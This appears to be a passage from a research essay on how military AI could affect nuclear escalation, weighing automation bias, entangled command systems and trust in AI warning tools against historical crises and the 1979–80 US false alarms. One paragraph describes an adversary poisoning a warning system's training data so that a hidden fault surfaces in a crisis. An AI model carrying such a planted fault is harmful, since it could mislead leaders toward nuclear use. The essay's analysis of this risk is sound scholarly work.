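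AI can widen the range of possibilities people consider, but it can't create new evidence about how real leaders behave. Zatsepina points out in *Waltzing into uncertainty* (2026) that many nuclear close calls may still be secret. An AI system trained on the public record would lack those cases, and its users might not know what was missing. Simulating more crises from the same few known cases would not supply the missing evidence.

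To judge what military AI changes, we need to compare people working with it to people working without it. In a hypothetical example, older software wrongly reports preparations for a nuclear attack in 2% of crises, and analysts catch 90% of these errors, so a false report reaches the leader in 0.2% of crises. New software makes half as many errors, but analysts trust it more and catch only 50% of them. A false report then reaches the leader in 0.5% of crises, so the overall system is worse even though the software is better. To do as well as before, the analysts would have to catch at least 80% of the new software's errors. Experiments on automation bias show that people with a good but imperfect aid can perform worse than people with none.

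Horowitz expects militaries to guard against this because they test their systems and want them to work, and because their leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. These are good reasons to doubt that a government would let a machine make the launch decision. They are less reassuring about bad advice from an AI system, which can mislead a leader who has kept full control.

### Attacks on shared systems

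James Acton argued in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that the vulnerability of command systems raises the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. SIPRI's examples of entanglement include American early-warning satellites, which detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system, which can launch missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads.

An attacker who disables an early-warning satellite to weaken conventional missile defences also removes part of the other side's nuclear warning. The victim can't be sure of the attacker's purpose and may feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them. AI could make a cyberattack on the satellite more sophisticated, or help a precision weapon find a command post. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* finds that advances in accuracy and sensing have made nuclear arsenals, and especially the systems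 that command them, less survivable.

This problem arose because governments chose to use the same satellites and launchers for nuclear and conventional missions, and an attacker could destroy them without AI. Separating the systems would reduce the danger whatever software the attacker had. AI might also reduce it in some cases. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, suggests that AI-assisted warning could help China tell nuclear from conventional weapons in an incoming attack. But this would require a detectable difference between them, and software that recognises an Iskander launcher may be unable to identify which warhead is on the missile.

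### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz suggests that the optimistic and pessimistic arguments could each be right at different times. His theory compares how well a technology works with how well people think it works, and divides its adoption into three stages.

At first, people expect too much of military AI. Militaries may field a system before it is ready, and operators who trust it stop looking for errors. Horowitz thinks AI is most likely to undermine stability at this stage. The danger is greatest when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system but developers have not solved its safety problems. Slower progress could reduce the danger because militaries would wait, but so could faster progress, which would give them a reliable system sooner.

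After disappointments or accidents, people may trust military AI too little even as it improves. Horowitz calls this a trust gap and compares it to the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading rifles were available. In a warning centre, a trust gap might lead officers to ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm.

In the final stage, which Horowitz calls calibration, experience brings people's expectations into line with what the technology can do. He does not claim that every technology goes through all three stages. He thinks a small trust gap could be useful in missile warning, since slightly sceptical officers are more likely to check a warning.

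Officers may find it especially hard to judge how much to trust a nuclear warning system. They can learn from years of peacetime operation how often it raises false alarms, but not how often it would miss a real attack, because there have been none. They would also have to reassess the system whenever a major update changed its behaviour.

### How conventional weakness encourages risky AI

Horowitz argues that a state's confidence in its second-strike capability will affect which risks it takes with AI. A state that expects to lose its weapons within minutes of an attack may think a faster but less reliable system is worth the risk. If it expects its weapons to survive, it can wait before responding and has little to gain from the extra speed. Suppose an automated system would prevent a disarming attack from succeeding but adds a 0.2% yearly chance of a mistaken launch. A government might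 accept the system if it puts the chance of a disarming attack at 1% a year, but would probably refuse if it puts that chance at 0.01%.

A state that expects to lose a conventional war already depends more on its nuclear weapons, and its stronger opponent may have conventional weapons that can reach them. These pressures can push the weaker state to accept the risks of automating warning, authorising launches in advance, or putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles that can stay away from vulnerable bases. Horowitz thinks North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might find automation more tempting than states with secure nuclear forces do.

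Horowitz's main example is Russia, which has shown interest in uncrewed bombers as well as the Poseidon underwater drone. He connects this interest to Russia's sense that its conventional forces are inferior to America's. The United States, by contrast, decided that its B-21 nuclear bomber would carry a crew, and the general in charge of the bomber force said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop".

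Russia has one of the world's largest nuclear arsenals, so it is an awkward example of a state that doubts its second strike. Its leaders might still fear American counterforce, or conventional weakness might matter even when a second strike is secure. Horowitz suggests that autocratic leaders may favour machines because they distrust their own soldiers, which could explain the Russian and North Korean cases regardless of the military balance.

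Conventional weakness, if Horowitz is right about it, contributes more to AI risk than a simple comparison of the factors would suggest. A dangerous warning system might directly cause a nuclear launch, but the government might never have bought the system if it had felt able to defend itself by other means. Reducing the imbalance could then remove some of the danger from AI, whereas banning the system would leave the state just as weak and looking for another solution.

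AI could also cause the conventional military imbalance. A 2018 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that new technologies are dangerous whenever they significantly shift the wider balance of power, even if they don't directly threaten second-strike forces. If AI makes one country's military much stronger, a rival may rely more on nuclear weapons and take greater risks with its own AI. SIPRI similarly warns that states may respond to conventional threats by widening the conditions for nuclear use. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, for example, includes drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify a nuclear response.

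### Misreading the opponent

Johnson concentrates on inadvertent escalation. He applies an account by the political scientist Barry Posen, who identified three causes: the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe; the confusion of war; and military doctrines that favour attack.

AI could increase the risk of nuclear escalation in three ways. A state might develop better surveillance to protect its own forces, but its rival can't easily tell whether the same system is meant to find missile launchers. False information can add to the confusion. Johnson cites the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, when fake news and doctored images spread online after a terrorist attack in Kashmir and encouraged calls for retaliation. A military that plans to begin a war by attacking air defences and command centres may also look as if it is preparing to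 destroy the enemy's nuclear forces, particularly if the enemy believes AI has made that possible.

Johnson argues that whether such an attack would succeed matters less than whether the enemy thinks it would. He finds that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate figures. So even if Glaser is right that disarming a major power is getting harder, China could still fear an American attempt. Better information might reduce that fear, although a government has little reason to believe a rival's assurances about secret software.

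Zatsepina looks at how AI might misinterpret Russia. Western governments usually understand deterrence as threatening a response to an attack. The Russian term *sderzhivanie* is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and includes active measures to limit an opponent before it acts. Russian doctrine also deliberately leaves the opponent uncertain about how and when Russia would retaliate. If Russia moved missiles during a crisis to discourage NATO from intervening, an AI system built around Western assumptions might classify the move as preparation for an attack and recommend a higher alert level, which Russia could misread in turn.

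Zatsepina presents this as a conceptual argument and makes no claim about which AI systems Russia uses in nuclear decisions. Human analysts already make the mistake she describes when they assume that Russian strategists think as they do. AI would add to the danger only if it made the mistake more often, spread it more widely or made it harder to challenge. A carefully designed system could instead interpret the same events under both Russian and Western assumptions and show where the interpretations differ.

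She doubts such benefits because she thinks the stabilising uses of AI depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust. Her argument is convincing for treaty verification, where both sides must accept the result, but less so for early warning, since a state can improve its own warning without its opponent's trust.

### New risks or old ones

SIPRI asks whether military AI creates new risks of nuclear escalation, worsens existing ones or changes the nature of escalation, but does not settle on an answer. Most of the arguments above describe existing risks that AI could worsen. Before machine learning was involved, states already hunted for each other's missiles, rushed decisions, misread their opponents and used the same satellites for nuclear and conventional forces.

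One newer risk is that an enemy could corrupt the data used to train a warning system long before a crisis, and the fault might appear only when the system was under pressure. If such a fault could cause a launch in a calm period, AI would be an independent cause of nuclear use. AI might also change the nature of escalation if it shaped so much of the intelligence reaching leaders that nobody could trace why they believed an attack was coming. SIPRI warns that this could make the paths to nuclear use more opaque, but nobody has shown that it has happened.

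### What would test the arguments

A military could test whether AI can find mobile missiles by hiding its own launchers among decoys and having its analysts use AI to track them all for several days. An attacker would need to know where nearly all the launchers were at the same moment, for long enough to strike, so the share found at some point during the test would be weak evidence of that ability. Governments would probably keep the results secret, so outsiders would have to look for indirect signs, such as small nuclear powers buying more launchers or raising their alert levels. These signs would show that a state feared for its missiles, but that fear could be mistaken.

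Exercises could also measure whether earlier detection gives leaders more time or just leads commanders to expect faster decisions. To test the effect of AI advice, researchers could give officers the same ambiguous warnings with and without it, include some false ones, and compare how many false warnings they pass on. To test Zatsepina's argument, they could ask AI systems and human analysts to interpret past Russian actions whose purpose later became clear. AI would add to the problem only if it was less accurate than the analysts or made their interpretations less accurate.

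Entanglement is harder to test deliberately. Ukrainian drones have struck Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar without provoking nuclear use, which is evidence against the idea that any attack on such targets leads to rapid escalation. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had less reason to interpret the strikes as the start of a nuclear attack than if the United States had launched them.

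Horowitz's claim about risk-taking predicts which states will adopt dangerous AI, but comparing Russia with the United States can't show whether military weakness or autocracy is the cause, because Russia is both weaker and more autocratic. Following one state over time would be more informative. If it began to automate nuclear warning soon after a rival gained a large conventional advantage, with no change in its own government, that would support his theory. If it automated at the same pace while its forces were becoming more secure, something other than military weakness would have to explain the automation.

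## Past crises: leaders' decisions and conventional defeat

Governments have already faced some of the choices in these models and arguments, though nearly always without machine learning. Some leaders have considered using nuclear weapons while losing a war, and others have wrongly believed that an enemy was preparing to use them. The cases can be compared by asking what was at stake politically, which side was losing conventionally, what technology contributed, and what stopped the escalation.

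### Cuba, 1962

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba that could reach much of the United States. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion and to make up for having far fewer long-range missiles than the United States. President Kennedy had publicly warned against this and feared that accepting it would weaken American commitments elsewhere, especially in Berlin. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade, and American forces prepared to invade Cuba.

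During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union was much weaker than the United States in the Caribbean. Its roughly 42,000 troops in Cuba could not have resisted an invasion for long, but they had about 100 warheads for short-range tactical weapons, which American planners did not know about. Moscow had considered letting its commander use some of them if an invasion cut him off. During the crisis it ordered him not to fire any without permission, but it had to rely on officers at the launch sites to obey. A conventional American invasion might therefore have led to a nuclear response.

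A smaller version of that danger arose at sea on 27 October. American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow, its batteries were low and it was extremely hot inside. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo, until Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped calm him. Other Soviet submariners have disputed parts of Orlov's account. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signals its ships would use, but it apparently never reached the submarine.

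The same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, cites Kennedy's decision not to retaliate as evidence that leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. Kennedy did hold back, but neither he nor Khrushchev could have recalled a torpedo if B-59 had fired one.

Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles on 28 October in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. In a RAND memorandum written a few years later, the American strategist Bernard Brodie concluded that the crisis showed Moscow "backing down in haste when resolutely confronted". He was working from an incomplete record. Kennedy had also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and American officials learned only in 1992 that the tactical warheads had been on the island.

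### The 1973 war

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and by the next day Syrian tanks had broken through on the Golan Heights. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, feared for the survival of the state. Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to one of the ministers, later told the historian Avner Cohen that Dayan had proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration in case Israel needed one. He said that two ministers objected and the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused. Azaryahu had heard this from his minister and gave the interview more than thirty years later, so his account is weak evidence for such an important meeting. Some writers also claim that Israel put its nuclear forces on alert. Leitenberg's (1995) outline history of nuclear threats and alerts lists that claim as "alleged".

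If Azaryahu was right, Israeli leaders discussed nuclear weapons because of the army's conventional losses, and Meir prevented their use. The army recovered within days, so she never had to decide what to do if it collapsed. Technology played little part in the deliberations.

Later in the month, Egypt faced defeat. Israeli forces had encircled an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire, and on 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that he might send troops alone if the United States would not join him. American officials responded by raising their forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness. The Soviet Union did not raise its nuclear alert. Egypt dropped its request for Soviet and American troops, and the United States pressed Israel to let supplies through to the trapped army.

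Although neither superpower was losing a war itself, the threatened defeat of a state without nuclear weapons was enough to cause a crisis between them, because they had committed themselves to opposing sides.

### How weakness becomes doctrine

Unlike Israel's ministers, who had to improvise, NATO decided in advance what it might do if it was losing. In the early Cold War, its governments believed they could not match Soviet ground forces at a price they were willing to pay. In 1954 NATO adopted MC 48, a strategy that called for using nuclear weapons from the start of a major war in Europe.

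This became harder to believe once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return. *The Return of Nuclear Escalation* (2023) describes NATO's choice as either losing a conventional war or starting a nuclear exchange that would be catastrophic for both sides. NATO therefore planned to fire a few nuclear weapons, probably tactical ones, to frighten Moscow into stopping. The formal models describe the same gamble by a leader who is losing a war. The paper argues that many of America's adversaries are now in the position NATO was in then.

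Pakistan has made a similar choice against India. Narang (2009), in *Posturing for Peace?*, distinguishes three nuclear postures among regional powers. A state with a catalytic posture uses its nuclear capability to draw a stronger ally into a crisis. A state with an assured retaliation posture threatens a nuclear response to a nuclear attack, and one with an asymmetric escalation posture threatens to use nuclear weapons first against a conventional attack. Pakistan moved from a catalytic posture to asymmetric escalation in 1998, while India kept to assured retaliation. Narang uses this change to separate the effect of posture from other features of the rivalry. He finds that the new posture let Pakistan pursue its aims more aggressively and led to more frequent and intense crises. But both countries also tested nuclear weapons openly in 1998, so posture was not the only thing that changed.

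*Pakistan's Nuclear Posture*, a 2010 Belfer Center policy brief by Narang, describes how Pakistan makes its nuclear threat against India credible. Pakistan threatens to use nuclear weapons against Indian ground forces, probably on Pakistani soil, at an unspecified but relatively early point in a conflict. So that it could do this even if India killed Pakistan's leaders or cut their communications, the Pakistani army gives lower-level officers control of the weapons and some authority over them. Few physical barriers may then prevent an officer from firing without an order. This strengthens deterrence, because India has to fear unauthorized use as well as a decision by Pakistan's leaders, but delegating control also raises the risk of theft and accidental escalation.

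Some Pakistani analysts reject much of this account. In *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, Yusuf and Zeb (2026) write that Pakistan was confident in its conventional forces and never considered relying excessively on nuclear weapons. They also say that Pakistan would have to take several steps before it could use such weapons, and that there is no public evidence that it began those steps in any crisis they studied. Moeed Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, so he knows the system well but also has a reason to present it as responsible.

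In 2002, Khalid Kidwai, the general who oversaw Pakistan's nuclear forces, set out the conditions under which Pakistan would use them. These were the loss of a large part of its territory, the destruction of a large part of its army or air force, economic strangulation, or severe internal destabilisation caused by India. The first two are close to complete conventional defeat, but the others are vague enough that India can't be sure what would meet them.

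### India and Pakistan, 1999 to 2019

In 1999, Pakistani soldiers crossed the line dividing Kashmir and occupied mountain positions near Kargil, overlooking an important Indian road. India attacked uphill and used its air force, but ordered pilots not to cross the line. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026) recounts that Pakistan's foreign secretary said his country would use "any weapon in our arsenal" to defend its territory, and that a spokesman soon denied the secretary had meant nuclear weapons. Bruce Riedel, a White House official at the time, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs of nuclear preparations. Both India and Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's army chief, denied moving nuclear weapons.

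By July, Pakistan was losing ground and international support. President Clinton told its prime minister to withdraw, and Pakistan did. Kargil is a rare case of one nuclear-armed state accepting a battlefield defeat by another, although Pakistan lost only the positions it had seized, far less than the losses Kidwai later described.

The next crisis began in December 2001, when gunmen attacked India's parliament. India and Pakistan put nearly a million soldiers along their border. India had the larger forces, but its reserves took over a month to arrive, and Pakistan's had less distance to travel. India's advantage was therefore smallest early on, when a quick attack would have been most useful. Brajesh Mishra, India's national security adviser, later said his government had been fairly certain that Pakistan would threaten nuclear use if Indian troops crossed the border, though he considered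 actual use "uncertain, perhaps doubtful".

The crisis flared up again in May 2002 after an attack on an Indian army camp. Pakistan tested several nuclear-capable missiles within days. In June, Richard Armitage, the American deputy secretary of state, obtained a promise from Musharraf, who by then ruled Pakistan, to stop militants crossing into Indian-controlled Kashmir. India never invaded. Nuclear deterrence probably contributed, but so did slow mobilisation and American diplomacy, and their effects are hard to separate.

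In February 2019, a suicide bomber killed more than 40 Indian paramilitary police. India responded by bombing what it called a militant training camp at Balakot in Pakistan, and Pakistan sent aircraft into Indian-controlled Kashmir the next day and captured an Indian pilot. Neither side was near conventional defeat, but each told Washington that the other was preparing nuclear weapons. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, wrote that his staff needed a few hours to convince each government that it was mistaken. Sood thinks Pompeo may have exaggerated. Each government also had a reason to alarm Washington, since that would bring American pressure on its opponent.

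The raid could have caused a more serious misunderstanding. Yusuf and Zeb point out that it happened at night and involved a type of aircraft Pakistan believed could carry nuclear weapons. Pakistan's leaders might have taken it for the start of an attack on their nuclear forces, but they waited until daylight to assess the damage. This was entanglement without AI, and the danger passed because Pakistan's government had several hours to find out what had happened, and took them. Pakistan later returned the pilot, which let both sides claim success.

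### May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which called the attack a false-flag operation. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) attributes the escalation that followed more to each side's perceptions than to objective conditions.

India attacked nine sites on 7 May with missiles, guided bombs and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they strike a target. Over the next three nights both sides attacked with drones and long-range missiles while their aircraft stayed in their own airspace. India struck nine airfields on 10 May. *Four Days in May* (2025) calls the conflict only the third case of serious, deadly fighting directly between two nuclear states, after the Sino-Soviet clashes of 1969 and the Kargil war.

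The fighting was heavier than in 2019, but Sood finds almost no nuclear signalling. According to War on the Rocks, Pakistan withheld its Babur cruise missile, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, because firing it might have looked like nuclear escalation. Reports that Pakistan had called a meeting of its nuclear command authority helped persuade American officials to intervene, though Pakistan's defence minister said no meeting took place. A ceasefire began on 10 May. Pakistan thanked President Trump for arranging it, but India insisted the two countries had agreed on it themselves.

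During the fighting, drones let each government attack without risking a pilot, which may have made attacks easier to order. They also removed the chance that a pilot would be captured, as one was in 2019. That capture raised tensions at first but later gave Pakistan something to concede.

The evidence about AI is much weaker. Su and colleagues' claim about the BrahMos missile concerns its guidance and is not evidence that AI influenced the decision to fire it. Automated guidance might have mattered if it had sent a missile to the wrong target, but political leaders had already chosen to attack air bases, including one close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres.

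India's actions since 2016 have also weakened one of Narang's conclusions. He wrote in his 2010 brief that Pakistan's nuclear posture had neutralised India's conventional options, and that limited retaliation would be militarily futile. India raided Pakistani-controlled Kashmir in 2016, bombed Pakistan in 2019 and struck its air bases in 2025. Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons first may still deter an invasion, but it has not deterred every conventional attack.

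### Russia in autumn 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the most recent case of a nuclear-armed state suffering a serious conventional setback. In September 2022, Ukrainian forces broke through Russian lines near Kharkiv and pressed Russian troops around Kherson, on the west bank of the Dnipro river. President Putin mobilised reservists, announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions and said he was not bluffing about using every weapon available to defend Russian territory.

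The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that American intelligence had estimated the chance of nuclear use at 50% or more if Russia's southern front collapsed and Ukraine threatened Crimea. The journalist Bob Woodward also reported a 50% estimate. William Burns, then head of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons.

Sceptics think Putin was trying to frighten Western governments into sending fewer weapons. American officials said at the time that they saw no sign of Russia preparing to use a nuclear weapon, and Russia gave up Kherson in November without using one. Intelligence officers may also have given leaders a high estimate of the risk because they thought failing to warn would be worse than raising a false alarm.

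Russia's withdrawal does not settle the dispute, because the estimate assumed a collapse that never happened. Russia moved its troops across the river in good order, and Ukraine did not reach Crimea. If the chance of a collapse was 20%, for example, a 50% chance of nuclear use after a collapse would add only 10 percentage points to the overall risk. Russia's restraint in November is better evidence of what it does during an orderly retreat than of what it would have done if Ukraine had trapped its army against the river.

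Several other things may have restrained Russia. The United States privately threatened severe consequences, China publicly opposed nuclear threats, and a tactical nuclear weapon might have achieved little against dispersed Ukrainian troops. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows which of these mattered most.

Technology had mixed effects in this war. *False Sense of Supremacy* (2023) argues that emerging technologies made Russia overestimate its superiority. If so, they contributed to the nuclear risk indirectly, by encouraging a war that Russia struggled to win. The Loop's *Using emerging technology for escalation management* argues that satellite images can help outsiders check nuclear threats against what is happening on the ground. An image of a closed storage site can make panic less likely, though it cannot show what a leader intends.

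### When a conventional war wears down nuclear forces

In the cases of Israel and Russia, the worry was that a losing government would deliberately turn to nuclear weapons. Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) examined a different danger on NATO's northern flank, in which neither side wants a nuclear war but conventional fighting damages one side's nuclear forces.

The Soviet Union kept many of its ballistic-missile submarines in the Barents Sea, near Norway, and protected them with attack submarines, ships and aircraft. In a war, NATO would have wanted to destroy those attack submarines before they reached the Atlantic and sank its supply ships. But NATO crews might have sunk missile submarines too, by mistake or because American plans treated them as targets. Soviet leaders would have seen their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack shrink, and could not have been sure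 that NATO wanted only to protect its shipping.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union began with 20 missile submarines and lost 5% of those remaining each day. It would have about 12 after ten days and 7 after twenty. No single loss would be decisive, but at some point its leaders might decide to fire the remaining submarines' missiles before losing them, or raise the submarines' alert level and make NATO fear an attack.

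*Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen 1992) extended the argument to an air war in central Europe. NATO planned to destroy Soviet air defences and strike airfields so that its bombers could slow an invasion. Some of the air-defence radars would also have helped Moscow detect a nuclear attack, and some of the airfields housed nuclear-capable aircraft. In Posen's view, this kind of escalation naturally accompanies conventional war and requires neither a malfunction nor a leader who prefers nuclear war.

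Conventional imbalance contributes to the risk differently in Posen's naval case than under NATO's first-use plans. Under those plans, a government could use nuclear weapons because its army was losing on land. In Posen's case, the danger comes from one side's success at sea, even if its opponent is doing well on land.

NATO and the Soviet Union never fought the war Posen studied, so his cases analyse military plans. They show how pressure could build, but not how leaders would have responded. The closest real example is the hunt for B-59, in which American crews on a conventional mission threatened a submarine without knowing it was nuclear-armed.

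### Does technology cause escalation?

In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), Caitlin Talmadge asked whether new technology during the Cold War created pressure to escalate that would not otherwise have existed, or helped leaders do something they already wanted to do for political or military reasons. According to Grauer's summary in *Article Review 137* (2020), she examined emerging nuclear weapons, precision targeting, and technology for attacking command and control.

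Talmadge's nuclear case was NATO's MC 48 strategy. According to South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, she found that NATO adopted its most aggressive strategy when it had only rudimentary means of carrying it out. By the time the technology was good enough, policymakers were becoming more cautious. If technology drove escalation, NATO's threats should instead have grown as its nuclear forces improved. NATO's conventional weakness and political choices came first, and leaders then looked for weapons that suited both.

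Across all three cases, Talmadge found little evidence that technology is an independent, primary cause of escalation that would otherwise not happen. She called it an intervening variable, meaning that it transmits or strengthens the effect of another cause. It was sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely sufficient. Grauer describes her as concluding that the targeting technologies could speed up pressures from separate political and military considerations. She gave technology a larger role in inadvertent escalation, especially where it makes striking first seem advantageous.

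South Asian Voices finds the same pattern in South Asia. Pakistan's plan for the Kargil operation predated its nuclear tests, and in 2019 India bombed Balakot without the Rafale fighters that Prime Minister Modi later said it had needed. But nuclear weapons may still have given Pakistan's generals the confidence to carry out the old plan, as Sood argues they did. The review also accepts that technology could have a more independent role between India and Pakistan, because they are neighbours, distrust each other and have unequal forces.

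Talmadge's conclusion is a good reason to doubt that AI would start a nuclear war between states that have no quarrel, but a weaker reason to ignore AI in a crisis. Even if escalation also requires a political cause, removing a technology would prevent the cases in which it was necessary. Technology may not be sufficient on its own, but no political crisis since 1945 has been sufficient for nuclear use either.

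Military AI also differs from the technologies she studied, which were mainly weapons or means of directing them, because a decision-support system can influence what leaders believe before they choose. Grauer adds that studies usually consider new technologies one at a time, although militaries will combine them.

### Defeats that stayed conventional

Nuclear-armed states have accepted conventional defeat many times. Chinese forces drove American troops out of North Korea in the winter of 1950, when China had no nuclear weapons and the United States had several hundred. President Truman told reporters he was considering using nuclear weapons, but he did not order it. The United States later lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan. Pakistan's retreat from Kargil and Russia's from Kherson are better examples, because the fighting was closer to home and, in Pakistan's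 case, the opponent was stronger.

The American policy institute NIPP (2023) argues that discussion of nuclear escalation often leaves out the reasons a state might hold back. Those reasons can be practical as well as moral. Nuclear use could bring retaliation, drive away allies, or fail to stop the enemy's army, and a leader who survives a lost war may be able to recover from it.

These cases are strong evidence that losing a war does not normally lead to nuclear use, but weaker evidence about wars that threaten the state itself. No enemy has yet destroyed a nuclear-armed state's army and advanced on its capital. The United States could leave Vietnam, and the Soviet Union could leave Afghanistan, without fearing invasion. In terms of the earlier inequality, losing harmed them far less than using nuclear weapons would have. Israel came closer to national defeat for a few days in 1973, but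 its army recovered.

### The cases compared

| Case | Political stakes | Losing conventionally | Role of technology | What helped stop escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Castro's survival, the missile balance, Berlin | Soviet forces, if the US invaded | Poor communications, hidden tactical weapons | Concessions by both leaders, officers' restraint |
| Israel, October 1973 | Possibly national survival | Israel, for a few days | Little | Meir's refusal, military recovery |
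| US alert, October 1973 | Superpower credibility | Egypt | Little | Soviet restraint, pressure on Israel |
| Kargil, 1999 | Territory in Kashmir | Pakistan, locally | Nuclear weapons may have encouraged the operation | Indian limits on air power, US pressure, withdrawal |
| India–Pakistan, 2001–02 | Terrorism, Kashmir | Neither | Missile tests as signals | Slow mobilisation, deterrence, US diplomacy |
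| India–Pakistan, 2019 | Terrorism, domestic politics | Neither | Dual-use aircraft and missiles | Time to check, US diplomacy, the pilot's return |
| Russia, autumn 2022 | Occupied territory, Putin's authority | Russia | Satellites and overconfidence, with opposite effects | Orderly retreat, perhaps outside pressure |
| India–Pakistan, May 2025 | Terrorism, credibility | Neither | Drones, fast missiles, some AI guidance | Withheld weapons, direct talks, US diplomacy |

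Every row in the table involves a political crisis, partly because historians look for crises when they choose cases. Five of the eight also involve an actual or threatened conventional defeat. If Azaryahu's account is accurate, this brought Israel closer to discussing nuclear use, and American officials feared it would do the same in Russia. The worst misunderstandings, on B-59 and in 2019, happened when no one was losing a conventional war. AI has a documented role only in May 2025, and that role was small, so the table cannot show how dangerous AI would be if militaries relied on it more.

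The table covers seven crises, and four of them involve the same two countries, which learned from one crisis to the next. Even if each crisis had carried a 10% chance of nuclear use, the chance that all seven ended without it would have been about 48%. The absence of nuclear use is therefore compatible with quite a high risk in each crisis.

Secrecy makes that risk harder to judge. Bennett observes that case studies of Cuba and the 1983 Able Archer exercise revealed much higher risks than leaders understood at the time. Historians took thirty years to learn about the tactical warheads in Cuba, and they may take as long to learn what Russia's leaders discussed in 2022. New records could also show that some reported dangers, including the one aboard B-59, were smaller than people now think.

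Every crisis in the table also ended without a nuclear explosion. American mediation helped in several of them, but no similar crisis ended in nuclear war because mediation was missing. Without such a case for comparison, historians can say what leaders did before they stepped back, but they cannot be sure which actions made the difference.

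## False alarms and automated systems in the historical record

In other episodes, the danger began when American, Soviet or Russian warning systems reported missile attacks that were not happening, and officers had a few minutes to work out what was wrong. None of these systems used machine learning, but the episodes show what people do when a computer display contradicts their other evidence.

Small alarms were routine. When a signal was ambiguous, duty officers at American command posts held a missile display conference. If a threat still seemed possible, they called a threat assessment conference with more senior people. The last stage was a missile attack conference, which would include the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), counts 3,703 routine display conferences in the eighteen months to June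 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and none had ever led to a missile attack conference.

Two of those four began with real objects. In October 1979, a falling rocket body looked like a submarine-launched missile on radar. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979), a military aide at the White House, told the national security adviser that the radar had indicated a launch "with high confidence" and predicted an impact off Oregon. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched missiles for training, and the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, the conference ended after five minutes, when officers knew the missiles would land in Kamchatka.

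### The simulated attack of November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the Pentagon and at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of attack, showed a massive Soviet missile strike. The strike looked realistic because the data came from software designed to simulate an attack. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that Minuteman missile crews received a preliminary warning, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president.

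Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a memo that Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded for President Carter to read. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, noticed something was wrong. The NORAD display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but working radars had detected none, and working satellites had seen no launches. The officers rejected the warning in under six minutes by Brown's account, or eight according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Brown also wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, which fits Forden's account only if the warning to the Minuteman crews did not change their readiness.

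The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* argues that officers were sceptical from the start partly because tensions were low. But relations were not especially good. Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents. He was particularly worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders at the time.

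Newspapers blamed a technician for loading the wrong training tape. The Archive calls this a distortion, because the simulation was part of a computer test and somehow reached the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure after months of testing. NORAD had earlier requested a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of money.

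### Random twos in June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles approaching from submarines, and seconds later, 200. NORAD had no sign of an attack when SAC called, but SAC still ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, describes what followed. SAC's screen cleared and then showed 2,020 missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and soon afterwards it showed 220 land-based missiles that had apparently already landed.

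Duty officers suspected an error from the beginning because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the attacks shown differed between command posts. The alert still lasted about half an hour. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

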